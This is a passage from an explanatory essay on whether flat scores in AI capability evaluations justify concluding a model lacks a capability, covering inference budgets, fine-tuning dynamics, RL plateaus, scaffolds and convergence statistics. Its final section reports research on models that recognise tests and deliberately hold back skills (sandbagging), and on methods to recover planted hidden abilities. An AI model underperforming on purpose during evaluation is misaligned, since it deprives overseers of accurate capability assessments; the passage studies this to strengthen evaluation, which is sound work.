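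A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts and three of Cooling Tower in ten. AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later version of the model from its development, so the comparison can't show whether the earlier version would have completed Cooling Tower with more tokens or more attempts.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. If both versions had the same success rate on The Last Ones, nine successes in 20 attempts would favour the newer version at least this much about 18 per cent of the time. For Cooling Tower, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the record of all other models as no successes in ten attempts. If that includes the earlier checkpoint, all three successes would go to the newer one by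 chance about 11 per cent of the time. But Epoch AI also describes the version released in April as much stronger than an earlier one, so the change of model is the most likely main cause.

McFadyen and colleagues' data also include the newer checkpoint, whose curve on The Last Ones is flat at the 100-million-token cap. With five runs of 32 steps, one more step in one run after the halfway point would have given a slope of 2.1, so no run can have gained a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Part of the reason may be that some runs had already completed all 32 steps and couldn't score any higher, however capable the model is.

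### Evidence for real plateaus

Some plateaus probably do reflect limits of the models. AISI says that until recently many models levelled off quickly on cybersecurity tasks because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods, so more tokens mostly meant higher costs. METR (2026) likewise draws the returns to extra spending as flattening sooner for AI agents than for people, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. AISI also suggests that extra compute helps little when an agent can't check its own work, and on HealthBench a model has no program to run or exploit to test.

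*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found plateaus among models from every release period it examined. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper grouped public results on four benchmarks by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Beyond some number of tokens, the averages leveled off or fell. Because the groups contain different models, this shows that the models that use the most tokens don't always score best, not that any one model would stop improving with more tokens. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling. The number of tokens at which scores peaked also generally grew over time.

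*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it tested the same models with different budgets. The agents worked on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, starting afresh for each budget. If an agent tried to finish early, the software prompted it to continue. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off, fluctuated or declined, though in some cases it declined from the start. Agents sometimes lost a correct answer as their record of earlier work grew longer. Asking them to summarise their progress, or having a stronger model check it, often raised scores but did not remove the plateau.

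McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't show these declines because a run gets credit for any correct answer it submitted. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. This difference in scoring matters less for a hacker, who can see whether an exploit works, than for someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

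Li and colleagues also give a statistical definition of a plateau. They test n tasks from a benchmark of N at a series of increasing budgets. For each step k, from one budget to the next, they calculate the average gain per task, d_k, and estimate its standard error, σ_k, by repeatedly resampling the tasks. The lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is

C_k = d_k − 1.645 × σ_k × √[(N − n)/(N − 1)]

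The plateau starts at the budget reached by the last step with C_k above zero. In one example, the open model Qwen3-235B attempted 189 of 1,909 search tasks with context budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three steps brought significant gains. For the step from 112,000 to 128,000, C_k was −4.5 percentage points, so the plateau starts at 112,000.

That is a small budget compared with those in the cybersecurity tests, even allowing for the extra tokens an agent uses by rereading its context at every turn, which context length doesn't count. McFadyen and colleagues' software didn't start summarising until a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues left methods that compress the context out of their study. Li and colleagues' plateau may therefore reflect a limit on how much unsummarised history the model can handle, rather than on how much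 total work it can use.

The definition also counts a gain that is not statistically significant as a plateau, so small samples make plateaus easier to find. If a fifth of the 189 tasks switch between right and wrong from one budget to the next, the average gain must exceed about 5 percentage points to be significant. Because 128,000 is only 14 per cent more than 112,000, a curve could be rising by more than 80 points per tenfold increase in budget and still show no significant gain between the two. Spacing the budgets more closely locates a plateau more precisely, as Li and colleagues note, but it also makes each gain smaller and harder to detect.

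To certify a plateau, evaluators need the upper end of the interval instead. They would choose the largest further gain they could tolerate and keep testing until the upper end fell below it. In the Qwen example, if a fifth of the tasks changed, the upper end would be a gain of about 5.7 points from 14 per cent more context.

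## Stationarity and late jumps during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas giving the model more tokens does not. The weights are usually changed by a random process that can have a real warm-up period and steady state, so the analogy with simulation can be exact here. Researchers have proposed tests for that steady state since 1983. When a test detects it, they change a setting and continue training rather than conclude that the model has reached its limit.

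### Gradient descent as a Markov chain

Training needs a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − γ × estimated gradient

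The learning rate γ sets the size of the step. If γ is constant and the batches are independent random draws, the next weights depend only on the current weights and fresh random numbers, so the weights form a Markov chain. The initial weights correspond to the empty queue.

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) works through a case with a single weight x. Let the loss be x²/2, so that the true gradient is x and the best weight is 0, and let each estimate of the gradient contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After t steps, the weight is

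x_t = (1 − γ)^t × x_0 − γ × (a weighted sum of the noise so far)

The x_0 term is the effect of the starting point and shrinks by the same proportion at every step. The noise continues, so the weight keeps fluctuating around 0, with a long-run variance of γ/(2 − γ).

Suppose x_0 is 10 and γ is 0.1. After 36 steps, the starting term is smaller than the long-run standard deviation of 0.23, and the average loss then stays at about 0.026. With γ = 0.01, the long-run loss is only 0.0025, but the starting term takes almost 500 steps to fall below the long-run standard deviation. Starting with a large learning rate and reducing it once the process is stationary is therefore faster, provided that one can tell when that has happened.

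### Tests for the end of the transient phase

Pflug's 1983 test detects stationarity by comparing successive gradients. Chee and Toulis (2018) developed it into a formal procedure in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*. Early in training, successive gradients mostly point the same way, so their inner product is usually positive. In steady state, a noisy step tends to carry the weights past the solution, and the next gradient points back, which makes the inner product negative. The test keeps a running sum of these inner products and, after a minimum number of steps, indicates stationarity as soon as the sum falls below zero.

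Chee and Toulis proved, under certain assumptions, that the test eventually stops, and they analysed its behaviour in detail for quadratic losses. They also showed how it can fail. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 3 would multiply the distance from the solution by −2 at every step. Successive gradients would then point in opposite directions, so the test would indicate convergence almost immediately, even though the weight was diverging.

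Lang, Zhang and Xiao (2019), in *Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization*, based their test, SASA, on a condition that Yaida derived in 2018. If the distribution of the weights x has stopped changing, so has their average squared length. One step of plain SGD with gradient g changes that squared length by −2γ(x·g) + γ²|g|². In steady state these changes must average zero, which gives

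average of x·g = (γ/2) × average of |g|²

In the one-weight example with γ = 0.1, both sides equal 0.0526. SASA uses a version for SGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. The condition holds for any loss function, as long as a steady state exists. Lang and colleagues assume that one does, which they say seems to be common in practice but need not be true in general.

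SASA records the difference between the two sides at every step. As in simulation analysis, it discards the first half of the record and groups the rest into batches to allow for correlation. It lowers the learning rate only if the entire 80 per cent confidence interval for the average difference lies within a small tolerance of zero. If there is too little data, the interval is wide and training continues at the same learning rate.

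Its successor, SASA+, works with a wider range of training methods but, unlike SASA, takes stationarity as the null hypothesis (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods*). SASA+ lowers the learning rate whenever the 95 per cent interval for the average difference includes zero, so noisy data make a finding of stationarity more likely. Suppose the true average difference is 0.5, so the weights are still moving systematically. With a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 and training continues at the same learning rate. With a standard error of 0.3, it runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, and the test indicates stationarity.

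In training, this error makes the learning rate fall too early. An evaluator who made the same error would report that a dangerous capability was absent. For inference budgets, Li and colleagues defined a plateau as a gain that isn't statistically significant, and this definition has the same weakness. SASA is a better model for evaluators because it requires evidence of stationarity.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a test closer to what an evaluator would do with a record of scores. They fitted a straight line to the recent training loss and lowered the learning rate when the line did not decline significantly. On two standard image-classification tasks, this test lowered the rate too aggressively after the first reduction, and the final loss and accuracy were poor. SASA+, which uses a statistic calculated from the weights and their updates, did better on the same tasks.

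*Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li and Xie, 2025) runs two copies of training with the same batches but different starting weights. Its statistic is the distance between the copies divided by their initial distance. In the one-weight example, both copies receive identical noise, so the noise cancels and the ratio after t steps is exactly (1 − γ)^t. With γ = 0.1, the ratio falls below 1 per cent after 44 steps. Li and Xie introduced the method partly because, of the older tests, Pflug's often reacts too early and SASA tends to react too late.

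Their proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. This assumption is outside knowledge, like the known number of states that makes exact sampling possible for a Markov chain. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so two copies could meet in the same valley while a deeper one lies elsewhere. The method still performed well in Li and Xie's experiments on a neural network for images.

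Formal tests haven't entirely replaced judgement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used random sampling to explore the weights around trained networks and checked the samples with the Geweke diagnostic. This compares the mean of the first 10 per cent of a run with that of the last 50 per cent. The diagnostic classed most runs as far from converged. The researchers attributed this to its sensitivity to tiny trends and accepted their settings, partly on the basis of other checks and inspecting the plots.

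### A steady state as a reason to change the setting

Zhang and colleagues combined SASA+ with a method for finding a good initial learning rate. When they trained an image classifier, the combined method lowered the rate twice, each time by a factor of ten, and did as well as the best schedule they had found by hand. The test had therefore indicated stationarity twice in one run, and each time there was more to gain at a lower rate. Evaluators who used a warm-up rule to certify elicitation, as proposed, would stop at the point where these researchers lower the learning rate.

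Comparing settings can also expose errors that no test within one setting can find. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that, outside the simplest cases, even the long-run average of the weights differs from the optimum. This bias is constant in steady state, so a truncation rule can't detect it. But Li and Xie cite a result that the bias is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a second run at a different rate would reveal it.

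The learning rate is also only one of many settings, and these tests can only recommend lowering it. *AutoSGD* (2025) criticises them for giving no guidance during the transient phase, when a higher rate might help. Its method repeatedly compares the current rate with a larger and a smaller one. Evaluators would benefit from a similar approach, because they learn more about a capability ceiling by trying neighbouring setups than by running one setup for longer.

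### Reinforcement-learning runs that jump late

Scores in a fine-tuning run can also stay flat for a long time and then rise abruptly with no change in settings. This happens in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the update depends on differences in reward among several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them.

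Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied how a model can escape this state. They adapted Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into puzzles in a new programming language that no model could have seen in training. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, these 12,800 failures put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.02 per cent on the average success rate.

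Training directly on a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. A test of the weights would have indicated a steady state here too, but only because the weights had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the model received partial credit for the share of test cases its program passed. Partial credit rose and levelled off, and complete solutions remained extremely rare.
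2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent. Then it rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved every test puzzle.

Sun and colleagues use "warm-up" to mean the partial-credit stage, which is a change of training method rather than a stretch of data to discard. This stage made the jump possible by producing a few complete solutions for the next stage to reinforce. Sun and colleagues call the delayed jump "grokking", a term researchers first used for networks that memorise their training examples and much later begin to generalise.

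Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so the 450-step plateau contained 345,600 attempts. If the success rate had been a constant 0.5 per cent and the attempts independent, the 95 per cent interval would have been about 0.48 to 0.52 per cent. MSER would have deleted little or nothing, so the record would have passed the half-run rule. It would probably also have passed the slope test of McFadyen and colleagues. Any gain in the second half of the plateau was less than 1 percentage point, and a gain below 0.3 points counts as weak growth. Small samples explained many of the doubtful plateaus in inference budgets, but more attempts at the same stage of training would not have helped here.

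Reaching the jump also took only a modest amount of compute. On 16 H100 processors, 1,000 steps took about three days, so the two stages before the jump took about 40 hours. Fine-tuning limited to one day would have ended on the plateau.

A larger model, Nemotron-14B, showed the same jump on the HAS puzzles. The Qwen model also showed it when learning to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero, then jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200. This training needed no partial-credit stage because the model could already solve a few of the problems.

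Other choices determined whether a jump happened at all. Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about equally hard, left the model on a low plateau. On a harder family, PREPEND, even training with partial credit failed. The partial-credit score rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. An evaluator who saw that score level off would have had little basis for predicting which family the model would later master.

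In one run, the Qwen model learned a family of pattern-recognition puzzles after a long plateau, and its success rate levelled off at a higher level, but further training eventually destroyed the gain. A warm-up rule is a poor guide to such a run because it treats the late observations as representative. Evaluators can guard against this by saving copies of the model throughout training and testing the most successful ones.

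### A theorem on plateaus

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) proves that a plateau can hide steady improvement. In the paper's task, a model has to apply L moves in the right order, and each move takes it from one of d states to another. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. The model can already carry out any single move but has to learn which one to apply next.

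Let Δ be the probability that the model gets one step right, minus the probability it gives to an arbitrary wrong state. The success rate on the whole task is approximately

1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δ^L

where 1/d is the chance of a lucky guess. The table gives Δ^L for a task of 45 moves.

| Δ for one step | Δ^45 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.90 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.95 | 9.9 per cent |
| 0.99 | 64 per cent |

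A model can therefore improve from 0.80 to 0.90 on each step of a task while its score on the whole task hardly moves. Training on the task itself also teaches the model almost nothing during that time, because the useful part of the gradient is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ). The improvement comes from shorter tasks in the same training mixture, which keep sharpening the model's choice of moves after their own rewards have levelled off.

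In the theorem, the training mixture contains tasks of increasing length, each about R times as long as the last. Progress on a length is visible when the average reward reaches 0.01, and the model has mastered it at 0.99. If R is large, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is of order

(L_max/γ) × d^(C − 1)

where L_max is the greatest length and C is a constant that describes how strongly the model has learned single moves. Once progress is visible, mastery takes at most the order of (L_max/γ) × L_next, where L_next is the length of the new task. Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors. Because d^(C − 1) is much larger than L_next, the model spends far longer on the plateau than on the rise. If R is a moderate constant, such as 2 or 3, the plateaus are much shorter, because the model begins to improve on one length while it is still learning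 the previous one.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model is a simplified transformer with one attention layer, which starts with no preference among the moves, and its knowledge of single moves is nearly perfect and frozen. The moves form a non-abelian simple group, so their order matters, and wrong sequences almost never reach the right final state. R and d both grow without limit. Training follows the exact average gradient, whereas a real run estimates it from a finite number of attempts. Tasks differ only in length, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may be hard because they need rare skills, planning or search. The theorem therefore explains how a flat score can precede a jump, but it can't predict when a given model will jump.

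Huang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers of a fixed length. With three or four digits, accuracy passed 90 per cent within 100 steps. With five digits, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture rose gradually in difficulty, accuracy on longer multiplications rose sharply, one length after another. When the mixture had wide gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. If accuracy stays at zero for a whole run, we can't tell whether it would have jumped with more training.

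Scoring each step would reveal some of this hidden progress, just as counting completed steps showed progress in simulated cyberattacks that no model had finished. Evaluators can do this when they can check a task's steps separately.

### Training curves that level off predictably

Many reinforcement-learning runs show no late jump. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs, mostly in mathematics, and found that stable ones follow an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve:

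R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

Here C is the computing power used so far, R_0 is the initial success rate, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the final recipe, which means a run makes 20 per cent of its total gain by half of C_mid and 90 per cent by three times C_mid.

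The largest test was a 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. Across three independent runs of the recipe, estimates of A varied by about 0.02. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a three-phase formula also fits the training rewards of three models well (R² of at least 0.91).

This is the best evidence for the proposal, because it shows that we can predict from a training curve where it will level off. Khatri and colleagues also use a truncation point, starting their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours because leaving out the earliest data makes the estimates more stable.

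But A is the limit of one recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase several times larger than the variation between runs. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised A. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower limits, and others became unstable and followed no predictable curve.

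Even for one recipe, the limit, A, is hard to estimate before the curve begins to bend. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that A can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to reach saturation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show why in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted the first 200 steps of two runs with a sigmoid, which has an upper limit, and with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has none. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. When they extended both runs to 350 steps, the model trained on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

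The fits predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the original computing power, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably. A fit is therefore most trustworthy when the recipe is stable, the curve has visibly bent, the test problems resemble the training problems and the forecast doesn't go far beyond the data. Evaluators trying to rule out a rare skill can seldom meet all these conditions.

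Averages can also hide a gain in the skill in question. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 held-out problems. If a model went from never solving 20 of those problems to always solving them, the average would rise by 0.02, which is no more than the usual variation in A. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model has never solved, for much the same reason.

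Training can also raise a model's average success rate without broadening the range of problems it can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that training often raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, training raised that share from 34 to 51 per cent for one model. Someone who can make many attempts may therefore do better with the original model on some problems and with the fine-tuned one on others, so evaluators need to test both.

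Before the first success, a sigmoid fit barely constrains the limit. Suppose a run as large as Sun and colleagues' 450-step plateau produces no successes. A curve with A = 0 fits perfectly. A curve that climbs from zero to 100 per cent, with B = 4 and its midpoint at 10,000 steps, fits almost as well, because it predicts an average of only 0.3 successes in the first 345,600 attempts and therefore a 75 per cent chance of seeing none.

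A few successes don't solve the problem if the rise is abrupt. With B = 2, going from 1 to 99 per cent of the total gain takes 99 times as much compute. To make the same climb with only 20 per cent more compute, B would have to be about 50, and you couldn't infer such a value from the flat part of the curve.

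## Changing scaffolds, independent teams and models that respond to testing

A settled success rate supports a negative result only if one fixed process produced the whole record, which is rarely true of elicitation. Evaluators read transcripts of failed attempts, find that the model misunderstood a tool or gave up early, and rewrite the tool, change the prompt or add training examples. Attempts after the change come from a new process with its own success rate and perhaps its own warm-up. Many improvements come only as fast as evaluators think of them, so a flat stretch in the success rate may mean only that they have run out of ideas.

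Setups on public leaderboards can change substantially while keeping the same name. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One scaffold appeared three times with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Liu and colleagues call a scaffold "a moving target" between submissions. An evaluator who saw only the lowest result would have concluded that the model could solve 40 per cent of the issues, although it solved 63 per cent with another version of the scaffold.

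### How much further elicitation adds

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much a modest amount of extra elicitation would add. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With the same simple scaffold, success rose from 5 per cent for the raw model to 30 per cent for the version OpenAI released in June 2023, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38 per cent, but this 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

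METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once its developer has trained it well as an agent. But METR tried only a limited set of techniques, could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, and still expected "substantial headroom to remain". The success rate stopped rising by 500,000 tokens per task, but that plateau was specific to METR's agents. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse with the same model.

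A newer comparison also found little difference. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's performance had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens, so METR measured it again with four times as many, and the preliminary results showed little change.

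Other teams have found very large gains. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a cybersecurity test on which Meta had reported 5 per cent success at exploiting one kind of memory error. Google's Project Zero raised this to 100 per cent with straightforward changes to the agent. On another test, five weeks of elicitation raised success from 40 to 92 per cent. Petrov and Volkov chose these cases because they show earlier underestimates, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often such gains occur. METR's results suggest that the typical gain may be small. A finding that a model lacks a capability can still be wrong if testers missed one exceptional gain, and that risk is hard to judge from an average.

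### Agents that refine their first strategy

AI agents can now fine-tune other models, and their logs show what happens while scores are flat. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to train a small language model for a benchmark within ten hours. They counted a new training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and anything smaller, such as a new learning rate, as a refinement.

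The agents changed strategy in only 74 (2.1 per cent) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by retraining all of the model's weights, and Codex by training only a small number of parameters.

The agent mostly used extra tokens to refine its first strategy. In follow-up experiments on school mathematics, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. On a harder mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. Even a written record that the current strategy had stopped working made little difference. When a second agent reviewed the work, the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions that kept its strategy and none of the 21 that would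 have changed it.

Lim and colleagues then copied runs partway through and told the agent in each copy to switch to a specific alternative strategy. With the same remaining budget, the copies beat the agent's own continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

The researchers copied one run per benchmark and chose both the moment and the new strategy themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a better strategy was available in these runs, but not how often one is available or whether human evaluators get stuck in the same way.

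### Continuing a run past its plateau

A claim that a run has reached a plateau is a prediction that more of the same work will bring little improvement. Evaluators can test this directly by continuing the run, which shows what happens at least up to the new budget. With a truncation rule, they instead infer later results from the shape of the existing record.

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. Their agents write programs that play games against a fixed pool of programs from past human contests. An agent can test its program against 128 opponents of its choice and have it rated against the whole pool 16 times. The run's result is the highest Elo rating any of the agent's programs reaches, and the program with that rating is the run's champion.

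The researchers took four games in which the model GLM-5.3 had done poorly and extended each run to three times the original budget. The agent kept its files and notes.

| Game | Champion's Elo, original budget | Champion's Elo, triple budget | Gain | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | 1441.2 | 1441.2 | 0 | 17, unchanged |
| LOTA | 2147.4 | 2147.4 | 0 | 22, unchanged |
| Miracle | 1436.8 | 1486.8 | 50.0 | 26 to 19 |
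| AntWar2 | 1977.1 | 2117.0 | 139.8 | 9 to 6 |

On the usual Elo scale, a program with a 50-point lead should score about 57 per cent against its predecessor, and one with a 140-point lead about 69 per cent. The largest gain came in AntWar2, where the original run had been improving, though with setbacks. The other three runs had long flat stretches, and only one of those runs improved.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the original budget brought these runs close to a plateau. But counting how many champions improved is a weak test, because a best-so-far score can rise by chance. If the agent had stopped learning and its ratings varied only at random, going from 16 ratings to 48 would still produce a new best with probability 2/3. On average, 2.7 of the four champions would then improve by chance, and two actually improved. The size of the gains is more informative, and evaluators should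 decide before the continuation how large a gain would count against a plateau.

Four cases are also weak evidence about other runs. If two of four improve, the 95 per cent interval for the share of similar runs that would improve is 7 to 93 per cent. Even if none had improved, the true share could be as high as 53 per cent. These calculations treat the runs as a random sample, but all four used the same model and procedure, and the researchers selected the games for their weak results.

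A continuation also tests only the current setup. In a separate run of Miracle, the agent studied replays of other players' matches instead of its own. It reached rank 15 with the original budget, while the continued run reached rank 19 with three times that budget. In another game, AntWar, the same change left the agent at rank 19 instead of 5. With so few runs, chance may explain part of both differences.

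### Comparing independent teams

A second team may begin with ideas that the first would never try. Statisticians use a similar check in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a probability distribution by simulating a Markov chain whose steady state is that distribution. A single chain can stay in one region so long that it appears to have settled. In 1992, Gelman and Rubin proposed starting several chains far apart and comparing the variation between them with the variation within them.

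Suppose there are m chains, each with n observations left after the analyst discards the early part. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a 2019 review, gives these quantities:

- W is the average of the variances within the chains.
- B is n times the variance of the m chain means.
- V = [(n − 1)/n] × W + B/n is an estimate of the total variance.

The Gelman-Rubin statistic, in the form that *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses, is

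R̂ = √(V/W)

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that multiplying the variance of the chain means by n puts B on the same scale as W. If the observations are independent and all the chains have the same distribution, B/W should be close to 1. Chains that still depend on their starting points have different means, which makes B large and pushes R̂ above 1. Analysts commonly accept convergence when R̂ is below 1.1 or, more strictly, 1.01.

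In elicitation, each team would correspond to a chain. The team's initial methods would be the starting point, and its scored attempts after tuning would be the observations to keep. Teams would need different tools and assumptions to start far apart, and they couldn't share results until they had finished.

Petrov and Volkov's data allow a rough trial. In a 2025 hacking contest with 62 challenges, an agent called CAI solved 20. Three agents from the research organisation Palisade, where Petrov and Volkov work, solved 5, 3 and 2. Treating each challenge as one attempt gives the following figures.

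| Agents compared | B/W | R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's three agents | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| All four agents | 12.2 | 1.09 |

All four agents together pass the 1.1 threshold, even though CAI solved between four and ten times as many challenges as each of the others. R̂ is insensitive here because it measures differences between teams against the large spread of individual pass-or-fail scores. Evaluators would do better to use B/W, or at least the stricter threshold of 1.01.

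When elicitation teams disagree, evaluators should go by the highest genuine result, whereas an analyst whose Markov chains disagree runs them for longer.

### Teams with the same blind spot

Palisade's three agents had almost the same success rate, about 5 per cent, because Palisade's software was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Another agent, CAI, reached 32 per cent. Without CAI in the contest, the comparison would not have shown that a higher rate was possible.

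Markov chains can fail in the same way. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) gives an example of three chains with an R̂ of 1.0053, although the estimated distribution was far from the true one. If every chain stays in the same region, their agreement can't show that another region exists. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* concludes that detecting the error requires some knowledge of the target distribution.

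Published comparisons give some idea of how much setups differ, though most vary only the scaffold, not the whole team. Liu and colleagues found that, for models with at least two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. The median range among repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model was 5.4 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of scaffolds, because some models were tested with as many as nine scaffolds and a range tends to grow with the number of results. The teams also differed in skill and effort.

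The comparison with repeat runs matters even more for small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks. But another model's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 in an identical rerun, so a difference half as large as the biggest scaffold effect could appear without any change of scaffold.

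How much the scaffold matters also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how consistently models rank under different scaffolds, with results from 0.151 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for open-weight models the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Many systems solve over 90 per cent of the tasks on that benchmark, which leaves little room for a scaffold to raise the score.

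Hardy and colleagues also calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 when the number of scaffolds is the main limit. The same reasoning applies to elicitation teams. Suppose teams' achievable success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of three teams would average about 8.5 points above the mean, and the best of six about 12.7. More attempts by the same three teams would give more precise estimates of their rates but would not improve their methods.

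### Tests with a planted ability

Independent teams could also agree on a figure that is too low if the model recognised the test and held back. This would violate the assumption that observing a process does not change it.

Researchers have tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide a known skill, measuring how much of the hidden performance each method recovers. Hoad and colleagues used artificial data for the same purpose when testing truncation rules.

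*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance when the task required a long answer. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, also recovered most of the performance on some tasks, but it was less reliable and sometimes made no progress when the model's initial answers were too poor.

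In the same experiments, when the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance improved but plateaued below the trained model's known ability, however many demonstrations the researchers added. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have concluded that fine-tuning had reached its limit, even though better demonstrations would have raised the scores further.

Later studies also report high recovery rates. Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) recovered full performance from every model with a hidden ability by training on one correct demonstration of the task. Prompting was unreliable, and training on other tasks was ineffective. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), one method succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. If those runs were a random sample,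 the method's true failure rate could be from about 5 to 32 per cent.

Simulation researchers have a large advantage in such tests because artificial series are easy to generate. Hoad and colleagues tested 201,600 of them, while Taylor and colleagues had ten models, some with nothing hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models were trained specifically in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a natural one. A high recovery rate on planted abilities is therefore weaker evidence about a new model than it appears, but a method that fails to recover them is a poor basis for a negative result.

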